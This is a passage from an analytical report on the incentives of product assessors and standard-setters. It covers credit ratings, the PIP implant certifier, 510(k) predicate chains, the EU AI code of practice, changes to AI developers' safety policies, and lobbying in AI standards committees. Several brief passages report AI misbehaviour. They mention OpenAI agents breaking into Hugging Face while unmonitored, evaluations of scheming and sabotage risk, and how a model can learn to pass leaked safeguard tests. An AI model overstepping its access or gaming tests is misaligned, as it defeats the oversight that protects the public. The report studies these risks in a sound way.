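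The evidence on competition is also divided. The share of ratings issued by Fitch, a third agency, grew from less than a tenth in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose most where Fitch grew most, and became less informative. In one test, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), a re-examination that tried to account for hidden differences between industries, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

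Shopping for favourable ratings is easier to observe. Kronlund (2010), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated how favourably each rating agency tended to rate a given company. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favoured their issuer, and companies often delayed less favourable ratings until after the sale. The effect was strongest for complex bonds that are difficult to rate. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default later, although investors partly protected themselves by demanding higher interest, a protection that patients don't have when they receive an implant.

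### What TÜV Rheinland missed

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. It had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company separate from TÜV SÜD, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's quality system and examine the implants' design file. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), its role was to verify the maker's procedures, not to test the finished products.

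TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In March 2010 French inspectors discovered the fraud after an abnormal number of implants had ruptured. PIP's founder went to prison and the company closed, so tens of thousands of women could sue only the certifier and its insurers.

#### The European ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical device directive required of a notified body.

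In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* in case C-219/15, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the maker's business records. But it did have "a duty to be alert". If it came across evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, and that national law determines when patients can claim compensation from them.

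This ruling gives assessors an incentive to look at fewer records, because they are then less likely to find evidence that would trigger a duty to investigate. The 2017 device regulation has since reduced this problem by requiring an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

#### The French rulings

French courts disagreed for a decade about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held that it was and ordered it to pay millions of euros. An appeal court cleared the company in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that decision.

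The gel purchases were central to the 2018 ruling. As Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains, TÜV Rheinland had said that it checked PIP's raw material records. Further investigation might have shown that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. The German case was decided on the basis that TÜV Rheinland never inspected business records, which helps explain why the German and French courts saw its duties so differently.

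In one set of judgments in 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld TÜV Rheinland's liability and accepted claims from 13,456 women (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected claims from 6,205 others whose documents didn't prove they had the certified model.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation (2023) set out the warning signs that justified an unannounced visit. PIP bought too little approved gel for its production, and none in 2004. Auditors had also found serious, recurring departures from the approved quality system, including in sterilisation and complaint handling. Instead, auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary played down the problems they found and recommended keeping the certificate. The court also noted that the subsidiary had grown steadily closer to PIP.

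The Cour de cassation overturned all or part of the earlier appeal judgments and sent the cases to Lyon, as TÜV Rheinland stresses, but one of its reasons went against the company. The Paris appeal court had decided that TÜV Rheinland did not need to make unannounced visits until September 2006, and the Cour de cassation found this inconsistent with the missing gel in earlier years. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that French rulings in 2024 again accepted that a certifier can be liable for failing to make such visits.

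TÜV Rheinland's best defence is that PIP deceived it. A criminal court found that it was a victim of the fraud, and that ruling is final. PIP hid the industrial gel and gave auditors false records, which might also have fooled an assessor paid by the government. The French findings describe auditors who were too close to PIP and too generous to it, as we would expect if being paid by the client makes assessors more lenient, but a single case can't show that the fees were the cause.

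### When clients can't easily shop

Clients can shop for a lenient assessor only if other assessors are available. About 20 notified bodies were authorized under the EU's new medical device regulation when it began to apply in May 2021, compared with 78 for medical devices in 2012. Manufacturers had to wait for appointments, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many older devices, partly because notified bodies couldn't keep up. If each application takes 18 months, trying five bodies in turn takes seven and a half years. A body with a full waiting list also loses little by rejecting a client.

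Notified bodies should therefore have become stricter in those years, but no study seems to have measured this. The regulation raised the requirements for clinical evidence at the same time, so even a clear rise in rejections would be hard to interpret.

EU law also directly restricts shopping around for an assessor. Under Article 53 of the medical device regulation, a maker can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. It must tell a new body about any earlier application that was refused or that it withdrew before a decision. Under the AI Act, a provider whose system needs a notified body must declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another one, and notified bodies must tell each other which quality systems they have refused to approve.

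Disclosing previous refusals can greatly reduce the chance that a bad product passes. In the earlier example, suppose that an assessor who knows about a previous refusal looks harder and has only a 5% chance of passing the product. The chance that at least one of five assessors passes it then falls from 67% to about 35%. But these rules apply only after a maker has submitted an application. The undercover reporters with the fake hip asked 14 notified bodies for quotations, and a real maker could compare their attitudes in the same way before applying to any of them.

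#### Reputation and liability

Assessors often argue that their reputation is worth more than any one client. This is plausible when mistakes are discovered quickly. In credit rating, Becker and Milbourn point out, defaults are rare and may happen years after a rating, so investors learn slowly which agency is accurate. Competition can further weaken the incentive to protect a reputation, because an agency that expects smaller future profits has less to lose by damaging its name. By this reasoning, a few profitable assessors may be more careful than many struggling ones.

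Supervision also seems to reduce leniency. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

Liability takes even longer to have an effect. PIP is first known to have used unauthorised gel in the early 2000s, and French courts were still deciding in 2024 what its certifier should have done. An auditor who approved the factory in 2004 could easily have retired by then. The threat of a large judgment probably influences a certification company's lawyers and insurers more than the auditor who has to write an unwelcome report about a client.

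### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Developers of frontier AI models mostly choose their own assessors, under both the EU's code of practice and the White House commitments.

Developers can't easily shop among evaluators, however, because there are few of them and they have specialised. A developer that dislikes Apollo Research's findings on scheming can't easily find an equally respected organisation to repeat the work. Specialisation may also reduce the pressure to be lenient. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms aren't vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to new competitors by finding niches.

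But a developer may be able to do without an evaluator. The code lets it go ahead if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified, and outside testing is largely voluntary in the United States. An evaluator that worries about being too strict is therefore more likely to fear that the developer won't invite anyone next time than that it will choose a more lenient rival.

#### Who pays the evaluators

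AI evaluators are funded in different ways. METR relies on donations. Its stated policy in 2025 was not to accept payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it used free model access and computing credits from them. The UK's AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the government. Irregular, which tests models for hacking ability, is a commercial company with outside investors, and its customers include leading AI developers.

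Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. It also needs donors, who may have their own views about AI risk. Commercial contracts could have an advantage if they require the developer to share information, as Bonsall's findings on credit ratings suggest.

The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 conditions rule out payment that depends on the findings. That prevents a crude form of bribery, but an evaluator on a fixed fee may still want the next contract. In Gujarat, plants under the old system could hire a different auditor the following year.

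#### How soon mistakes come to light

Concern for their reputation should make evaluators more careful with some AI tests than with others. If an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards are strong and users get around them within a week of release, everyone can see the mistake. If it wrongly reports that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, the error may stay hidden for years, and the first evidence could be an attack. Even then, investigators might struggle to establish how much the model contributed. This incentive is therefore weakest for the risks where a mistake would do the most harm.

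The Forum also wants several evaluation organisations to work at each company. The benefit depends on who controls the results. If a developer can commission five evaluations and publish only the best, a bad product again has a 67% chance of getting through. If the developer must publish all five and every evaluator must approve, the chance falls to 0.03%.

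## Can the bar fall when each product is judged against the last one?

The bar can fall even when the assessor has no reason to please a client. If "acceptable" means "no worse than what is on the market", the assessor has to allow a small margin for measurement error, so each product can be slightly worse than the one before. The result is ratcheting laxity, in which the bar falls in small steps, each justified by comparison with the last, and never rises again.

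### Ten small losses

Suppose an assessor compares each new version of the wrist-fracture software with the version before it, and accepts a result one percentage point worse. As in the earlier example, doctors find 91% of fractures with the first product and 84% when working alone. The table compares this rule with one that measures every version against the first product.

| Version | Lowest accepted result, against the previous version | Fractures missed among 200 | Lowest accepted result, against the first product | Fractures missed among 200 |
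|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st successor | 90% | 20 | 90% | 20 |
| 4th successor | 87% | 26 | 90% | 20 |
| 7th successor | 84% | 32 | 90% | 20 |
| 8th successor | 83% | 34 | 90% | 20 |
| 10th successor | 81% | 38 | 90% | 20 |

Doctors could do worse with the eighth successor than with no software. With the three-point margin the company chose in the earlier example, this could already happen with the third successor.

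The assessor would probably not notice any single step. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 91% to 90%, a study would need about 13,500 fractures for each product, and the company in the example tested 400. Detecting the whole drop from 91% to 81%, by comparing the tenth successor with the first product, takes fewer than 200 per product.

Makers don't have to use the allowance, and many improve their products because customers want better ones. But if a maker can choose any product on the market as its comparator, it can pick the weakest, so better competitors don't change what it has to prove.

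A fixed minimum, like the safety rules in the Kalkar case, stays the same as technology improves. An assessor could require a product to perform close to the best current product and never below that minimum.

### How the US clears medical devices

The best-known system of this kind is the American 510(k) process. Under a 1976 law, makers of most medium-risk medical devices must show the FDA that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market, called a predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way. Devices on sale before the law could serve as predicates without any review, so a chain of comparisons can end in a device the FDA never examined. The riskiest devices normally need premarket approval instead, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

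In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg found 95 different devices in the ancestry of a hip implant that its maker, DePuy, had recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. They report that many of these earlier devices were never assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that doctors no longer use some of them because of poor results. A maker can also claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, and so combine features that no single earlier device had. Each comparison may be reasonable, yet the result can be an implant that nobody has tested in patients.

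Surgical mesh has a similar history. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two predated the 1976 law. For six others, the FDA's database lacked the summary that the law requires. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results, and none contained clinical data.

A maker can even use a recalled device as a predicate, unless the FDA itself removed it from the market or a court found that it broke the law. In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Kadakia and colleagues identified the predicates of 127 devices that had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. They found that 56 of the devices (44%) had relied on a predicate with a recall of the same class. Devices with such a predicate were more than six times as likely to have a serious recall as matched devices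 without one. This suggests that a recall should count against a predicate, though it doesn't prove that the comparison caused the fault, since some kinds of device are hard to make safely. The FDA proposed guidance in 2023 that would also treat a recall as a mark against a predicate.

#### The defence of 510(k)

Most cleared devices are never recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 197 of 3,194 cleared devices (6.2%), 11 of them in the most serious class. Devices with premarket approval are recalled more often. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* found that the chance of a recall within nine years was 12.6% for cleared devices and 32.0% for approved ones. For the most serious recalls, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%.

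This support is weaker than it looks, because premarket approval covers the most dangerous products, such as implanted defibrillators. A popular statistic on the other side is also weak. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that 80 of 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 (71%) involved cleared devices. But from 2003 to 2007 the FDA received more than 60 times as many 510(k) submissions as original applications for premarket approval, so cleared devices should account for most recalls even if they are quite safe. A more worrying finding is that 13 of the 80 recalls involved high-risk devices, which are supposed to go through premarket approval.

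Premarket approval, the stricter process, doesn't guarantee good evidence either. UCSF (2013) quotes Redberg as saying it doesn't always involve randomised trials, which she wants for high-risk devices. But for a new thermometer or scalpel, a trial would mostly add cost and delay, and comparison with a familiar product makes sense.

Recall figures also can't show whether quality is gradually falling. A company recalls a hip implant that poisons patients, but it wouldn't recall fracture software for finding 90% of fractures instead of 91%. Registries that record how often surgeons replace each model of hip implant would be a better source, because researchers can use them to compare new models with the best older ones.

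### Can a chain form under the EU's code?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also judges models by comparison. Under Appendix 2, a new model gets lighter treatment for a particular risk, including an exemption from outside evaluation, if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates of its report to the AI Office.

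Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for a reference model:

1. It was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. Otherwise, it must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

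The developer must then compare the new model with the reference and foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. The developer must add a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report.

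Suppose model A passes the full assessment and scores 40 on a biology test, and the developer treats a two-point gain as minor. Model B scores 42, so it gets a lighter assessment. If model C, which scores 44, can then be compared with B instead of A, and each later model with the one before it, the tenth model after A could score 60 without an outside evaluator having tested any of the ten before release.

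The wording seems to prevent this. Unless B was on the market before the code, it can become a reference only by completing the "full" assessment. If a reference model loses its status, the developer must complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment for any model that relied on it. This implies that B, which relied on exemptions, hasn't completed the full assessment. The developer would have to compare C with A, and a four-point gain is harder to call minor. A developer could reply that B completed every step the code required. The stricter reading fits the text better, but the AI Office could remove the doubt with a sentence of guidance.

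Models from before July 2025 resemble the medical devices from before 1976, since they can serve as references without an assessment under the code. They are less of a problem, though, because a new frontier model usually scores too far above anything from early 2025 for its developer to use such an old model as the reference. The exemption mainly helps smaller and cheaper models.

The code also gives developers six months to find another reference or do the work they skipped when a reference model loses its status, whereas under 510(k) an American device normally keeps its clearance after its predicate is recalled. But a developer may have replaced its model before the six months are up.

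One of the code's comparisons between models can only become more lenient. A developer has no security duties under the code for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption is sound because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But nobody can take back a downloaded model, so a single release by a company that never signed the code can permanently end these duties for every signatory's weaker models.

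### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Even if every model goes through the full assessment, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable and can change that limit between models. Some developers' safety frameworks explicitly allow them to do this in response to a rival's behaviour.

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. It may make the change only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause drew criticism when it appeared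 (Fortune, 2025).

Two companies with this rule couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. The lower limit depends on the most careless developer with an equally dangerous model. The clause doesn't oblige OpenAI to restore its safeguards if that developer improves, so a rival's temporary lapse could lower the bar permanently.

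OpenAI has a separate document for the EU code and California's law. The document's section on accepting risk has no competitor clause, which is consistent with the AI Office's view that companies should rarely use one.

#### Anthropic's change of policy

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

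Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

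The argument has force because the public faces the combined risk from all developers. But any developer can make the same argument, and if all of them do, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk grows. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It will delay as needed if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it doesn't yet match them. It makes no promise for the hardest case, a close race against a careless rival, although it writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If Anthropic relies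 heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. It must also publish its comparison with competitors.

The policy's changelog, together with the version history published by Anthropic (2026), makes it possible to look for a ratchet. These four changes each relaxed a requirement:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
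|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Regular evaluations at least every six months instead of three | The short interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones; the latest round had been three days late |
| May 2025 | One security level no longer covers theft by any sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft wasn't the main danger at that level |
| February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause | Careless rivals would set the pace |
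| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see unredacted risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information is highly sensitive, and the company is growing |

Each reason is plausible on its own, which fits the definition of ratcheting laxity. But other changes made the policy stricter. The February version introduced regular public risk reports, and in April the trust gained the power to require outside reviews of those reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also promises to try not to lower its published safety goals simply because it can't reach them. Overall, the policy now requires more disclosure but constrains the company less.

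#### Anchors in 2021 and 2023

Both companies have also tied some thresholds to a specific year. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for the EU and California, one risk tier for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the "tools available in 2021". Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of these weapons is defined relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

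This matters for uplift studies that compare people with and without a model. Suppose people with 2021 tools score 25% on a planning exercise, and each of four successive models adds ten points. If the comparison group always has the previous model, each study would find a ten-point gain, which might seem modest, but a study comparing the fourth model with 2021 tools would find a gain of 40 points.

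### When a test wears out

A bar can also lose its meaning while the required score stays the same. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI helped create in 2024 and developers widely used to compare models. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

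The effect of a leaked test depends on what the test measures. If questions about dangerous biology leak into training data, the model may look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add safeguards it doesn't need. If the prompts for a test of safeguards leak, the model can learn to refuse exactly those prompts, and an assessor will pass a model that still answers the same requests when they are worded differently.

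When a test has become too easy, a much more capable model can still meet the benchmark condition in Appendix 2 of the code. If a reference model and its successor both score 98%, the successor meets the condition, however much better it is at harder tasks. To guard against this, the code requires benchmarks that are at least state of the art. A developer must also update its report when better evaluation methods or new findings seriously undermine its case that the risks are acceptable.

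Developers face the same difficulty with their own thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as if the model were closer to the threshold. This was a cautious response to a test that had become less useful, since the company could have kept relying on its own judgement that the model was below the threshold.

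### When the bar rose

Regulators and developers have also raised requirements, often after something went wrong. In 2016 the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips. It has also worked with manufacturers on new standards for these hips and examined failed implants that surgeons had removed. Smart-card certifiers, by contrast, revise their attack ratings routinely.

OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. In August OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, and paused about two weeks of training. It also began requiring a new kind of monitoring when its most capable models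 undergo reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on rewards. The monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds roughly 20% to the computing required, which gives OpenAI a reason to want its rivals to adopt it too.

In September, OpenAI gave its Astra model the highest rating for hacking ability, the first time it had given any model that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the rating requires stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The requirement would be absolute, because a developer would have to argue that its own training is safe, whatever its rivals do.

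On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back new frontier models because its filters for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay could grow if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The company's practice here was stricter than its written policy, but the pause is voluntary and Anthropic can end it at any time.

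In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can raise the bar. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He concedes that commercial competition also pushes the bar down. His account is plausible for practices that job applicants can see and compare, such as publishing risk reports, but few applicants could judge whether a company had quietly chosen an easier test.

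His best example is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to in the autumn. A White House accord then advocated similar steps across the industry. But the summer's incidents had also given the other companies their own reasons to accept outside scrutiny, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example contributed.

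## Whose interests shape the informal benchmark?

Capture occurs when those bound by a rule, or those who profit from it, control its content. It is hard to prove because the people with a stake in a benchmark are often those who understand the subject best. For example, a consultancy helped write the 2019 guideline on medical AI, but its involvement doesn't show whether the guideline served the consultancy better than it served patients.

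A convincing case that a group shaped the benchmark in its own interest needs evidence that the group could decide the content, and that the content benefits the group at the expense of the rule's purpose. The evidence to look for depends on which group might gain.

| Group | What it could gain | Evidence of capture | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated firms | Requirements they already meet, or that only they can afford | They block workable, stricter proposals, and harmful products still pass | They hold most of the seats |
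| Assessors and consultants | More paid work | The benchmark demands audits or paperwork that find few extra faults, and excludes cheaper checks that work as well | They wrote the first draft |
| A narrow expert community | Funding and recognition for its own methods | The same people propose, review and approve a method, and dismiss rival methods without testing them | They know each other or used to be colleagues |

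Tobacco standards come close to showing that regulated firms shaped a benchmark in their own interest. In 2018 RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, and the Dutch food safety authority left the national committee on tobacco standards. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024) reports that the tobacco industry held eight of the committee's ten seats and had repeatedly outvoted them. The international test method lets air into the smoke through tiny holes in the cigarette filter, which smokers partly cover with their lips and fingers. When RIVM taped over the holes, it measured up to 17 times as much nicotine. A better method was therefore available, and the industry majority benefited from the old one. The proof is still incomplete, because the Dutch committee represented only one country in an international decision.

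### Who sits on the European AI committee

Formal standards show how much influence interested parties can have even with public procedures, which informal benchmarks skip. JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts the AI standards, doesn't publish a list of members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, found 143 people linked to the committee. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added people whom others described as involved and a few from conference pages and similar sources.

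| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% combines corporations and consultancies. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter worked for US companies, including four current employees each of Microsoft and IBM.

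This method misses people who don't advertise their membership. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, corporations and consultancies could make up anywhere from 39% to 68% of them, depending on who the missing 57 were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership. But consultants can use a committee seat to attract clients, so they may well be easier to find on LinkedIn than civil servants.

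The committee's secretariat did not respond when the researchers asked for a list of participants, but the European Commission did reply. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry was still in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. Thirteen months later, however, it cited to the European Ombudsman a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

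These two counts may not conflict. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample counted as independents, the share outside corporations would rise from 45% to 62%. Which group has the majority therefore depends on how one classifies consultants, who don't have to declare publicly whom they represent. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that only participants can use, and the Commission gave no response rate.

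#### Votes and voices

National delegations vote on the drafts, so the balance in national committees matters too. According to the campaigners' figures in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), corporate interests make up 56% of the committee in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. Four organisations that receive EU funding to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment can join the European discussions but cannot vote.

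A multinational can join the national committee in every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have "the same line manager". A former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC described a similar pattern. If a committee judges consensus by how many countries support a proposal, one company's view can look like the view of several countries.

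An officer on a national committee said that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, membership numbers are a poor measure of influence, and a narrow set of experts could capture the small writing group as easily as companies could.

### The standard that lost and spread anyway

The fight over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is better evidence than any count of committee seats because it shows what companies asked for and what they got. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committee, large technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text was also the European committee's editor for the subject.

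The attempt failed. Other experts objected that the standard covers an organisation's processes, while the Act covers products. The Commission found that the standard also treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company using the standard's wider definition could weigh harm to people against lost profit. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, which eventually produced EN 18286.

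So a large corporate presence didn't decide the outcome, at least on this question, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees told Corporate Europe Observatory they suspected that companies wanted delay, but they offered no proof, and a sincere disagreement would also have taken time.

The companies may still have gained much of what they wanted, because certificates to ISO/IEC 42001 are filling the standards gap anyway. Customers and consultants can adopt a standard as a benchmark without asking whether its definition of risk fits the law. The Commission's review stopped the text from providing a presumption of conformity, but no equivalent review covers the benchmarks that the market accepts as good enough.

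### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission made several arguments:

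- **Drafts aren't law.** The 2024 court ruling on toy safety standards rested on an "overriding public interest" in access, as Euronews (2024) reported. The Commission argued that this covers only standards cited in the Official Journal, and not drafts, minutes or agendas.
- **Disclosure would cost money.** CEN and CENELEC depend on selling standards, and publishing preparatory texts would harm their commercial interests.
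- **The Commission doesn't have the names of employers.** The committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.
- **Stricter conflict rules would exclude the wrong people.** Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under that rule, companies that provide AI systems couldn't take part.
- **Other checks exist.** Seven officials observe the committee's work. A dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and the European Parliament and member states can object to a finished standard.

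The commercial argument makes sense for draft texts, since fewer people might buy a standard if they could read a nearly final version for free. It is much weaker for a list of employers, which nobody would buy instead of a standard. The argument about missing information is also weaker than it sounds, because the Commission's request obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved different interests, and the Commission could use those reports to ask for the information. Data protection, which the Commission raised in 2025, is a more serious concern, but the committee could publish the number of experts from each company without naming them.

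Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* that Parliament and the member states can object to a harmonised standard but cannot veto it. If they object, the Commission decides whether to keep the standard.

In a letter published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho wrote that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission has to require more openness.

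The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of their work was meaningful. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent, and issued a series of suggestions. Her office announced this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

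The decision supports the Commission on accountability and the campaigners on openness. It doesn't settle whether companies have captured the committee. Answering that would require comparing proposals with results. Suppose the committee accepted 60% of companies' comments and 30% of those from civil society. The gap might mean favouritism, or it might mean that companies sent in more corrections of typing errors. A researcher would have to look only at comments that would affect the cost or the level of protection, and check why the committee rejected the ones it did. Outsiders can't do this because, under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies involved.

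There would be nowhere to file a similar complaint about an informal benchmark. The Ombudsman oversees EU institutions, so she couldn't examine how an association of notified bodies wrote its questionnaire, or why a developer and its evaluator chose a particular test.

### Assessors and consultants

The consultancies Deloitte and Ernst & Young (EY) each have more than one representative on the committee drafting formal AI standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The Commission had earlier used EY to check draft standards in other fields, but it decided to check the AI standards itself. This avoids having a firm with staff on the committee and clients in the industry judge the committee's work.

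Companies that sell assessments also take part in the debate about how much assessment the law should require. Berendt and colleagues' first recommendation is mandatory, independent third-party audits. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a German company that tests and certifies IT products. Their employer could gain from the proposal, but the other seven authors come mainly from universities and research institutes, and the paper states everyone's affiliation. The proposal may also be right. The pollution audits in Gujarat became far more accurate once factories no longer chose and paid their auditors, though a mandatory audit that the client still pays for would lack that advantage.

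The way to test for capture here is to have outside auditors examine a random sample of hiring tools that have already passed the maker's own assessment. If they found serious faults in many of the tools, the demand for audits would be justified, whoever profits from it. If they mostly found missing paperwork, the demand would look more like a way to create work for auditors. No such study of AI systems under the Act can exist yet, because the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027.

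The AI Office's January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations will be an early case to watch. It would be a bad sign if the Office adopted the evaluators' conditions on access and payment but not those on conflicts of interest.

### What evaluators need from developers

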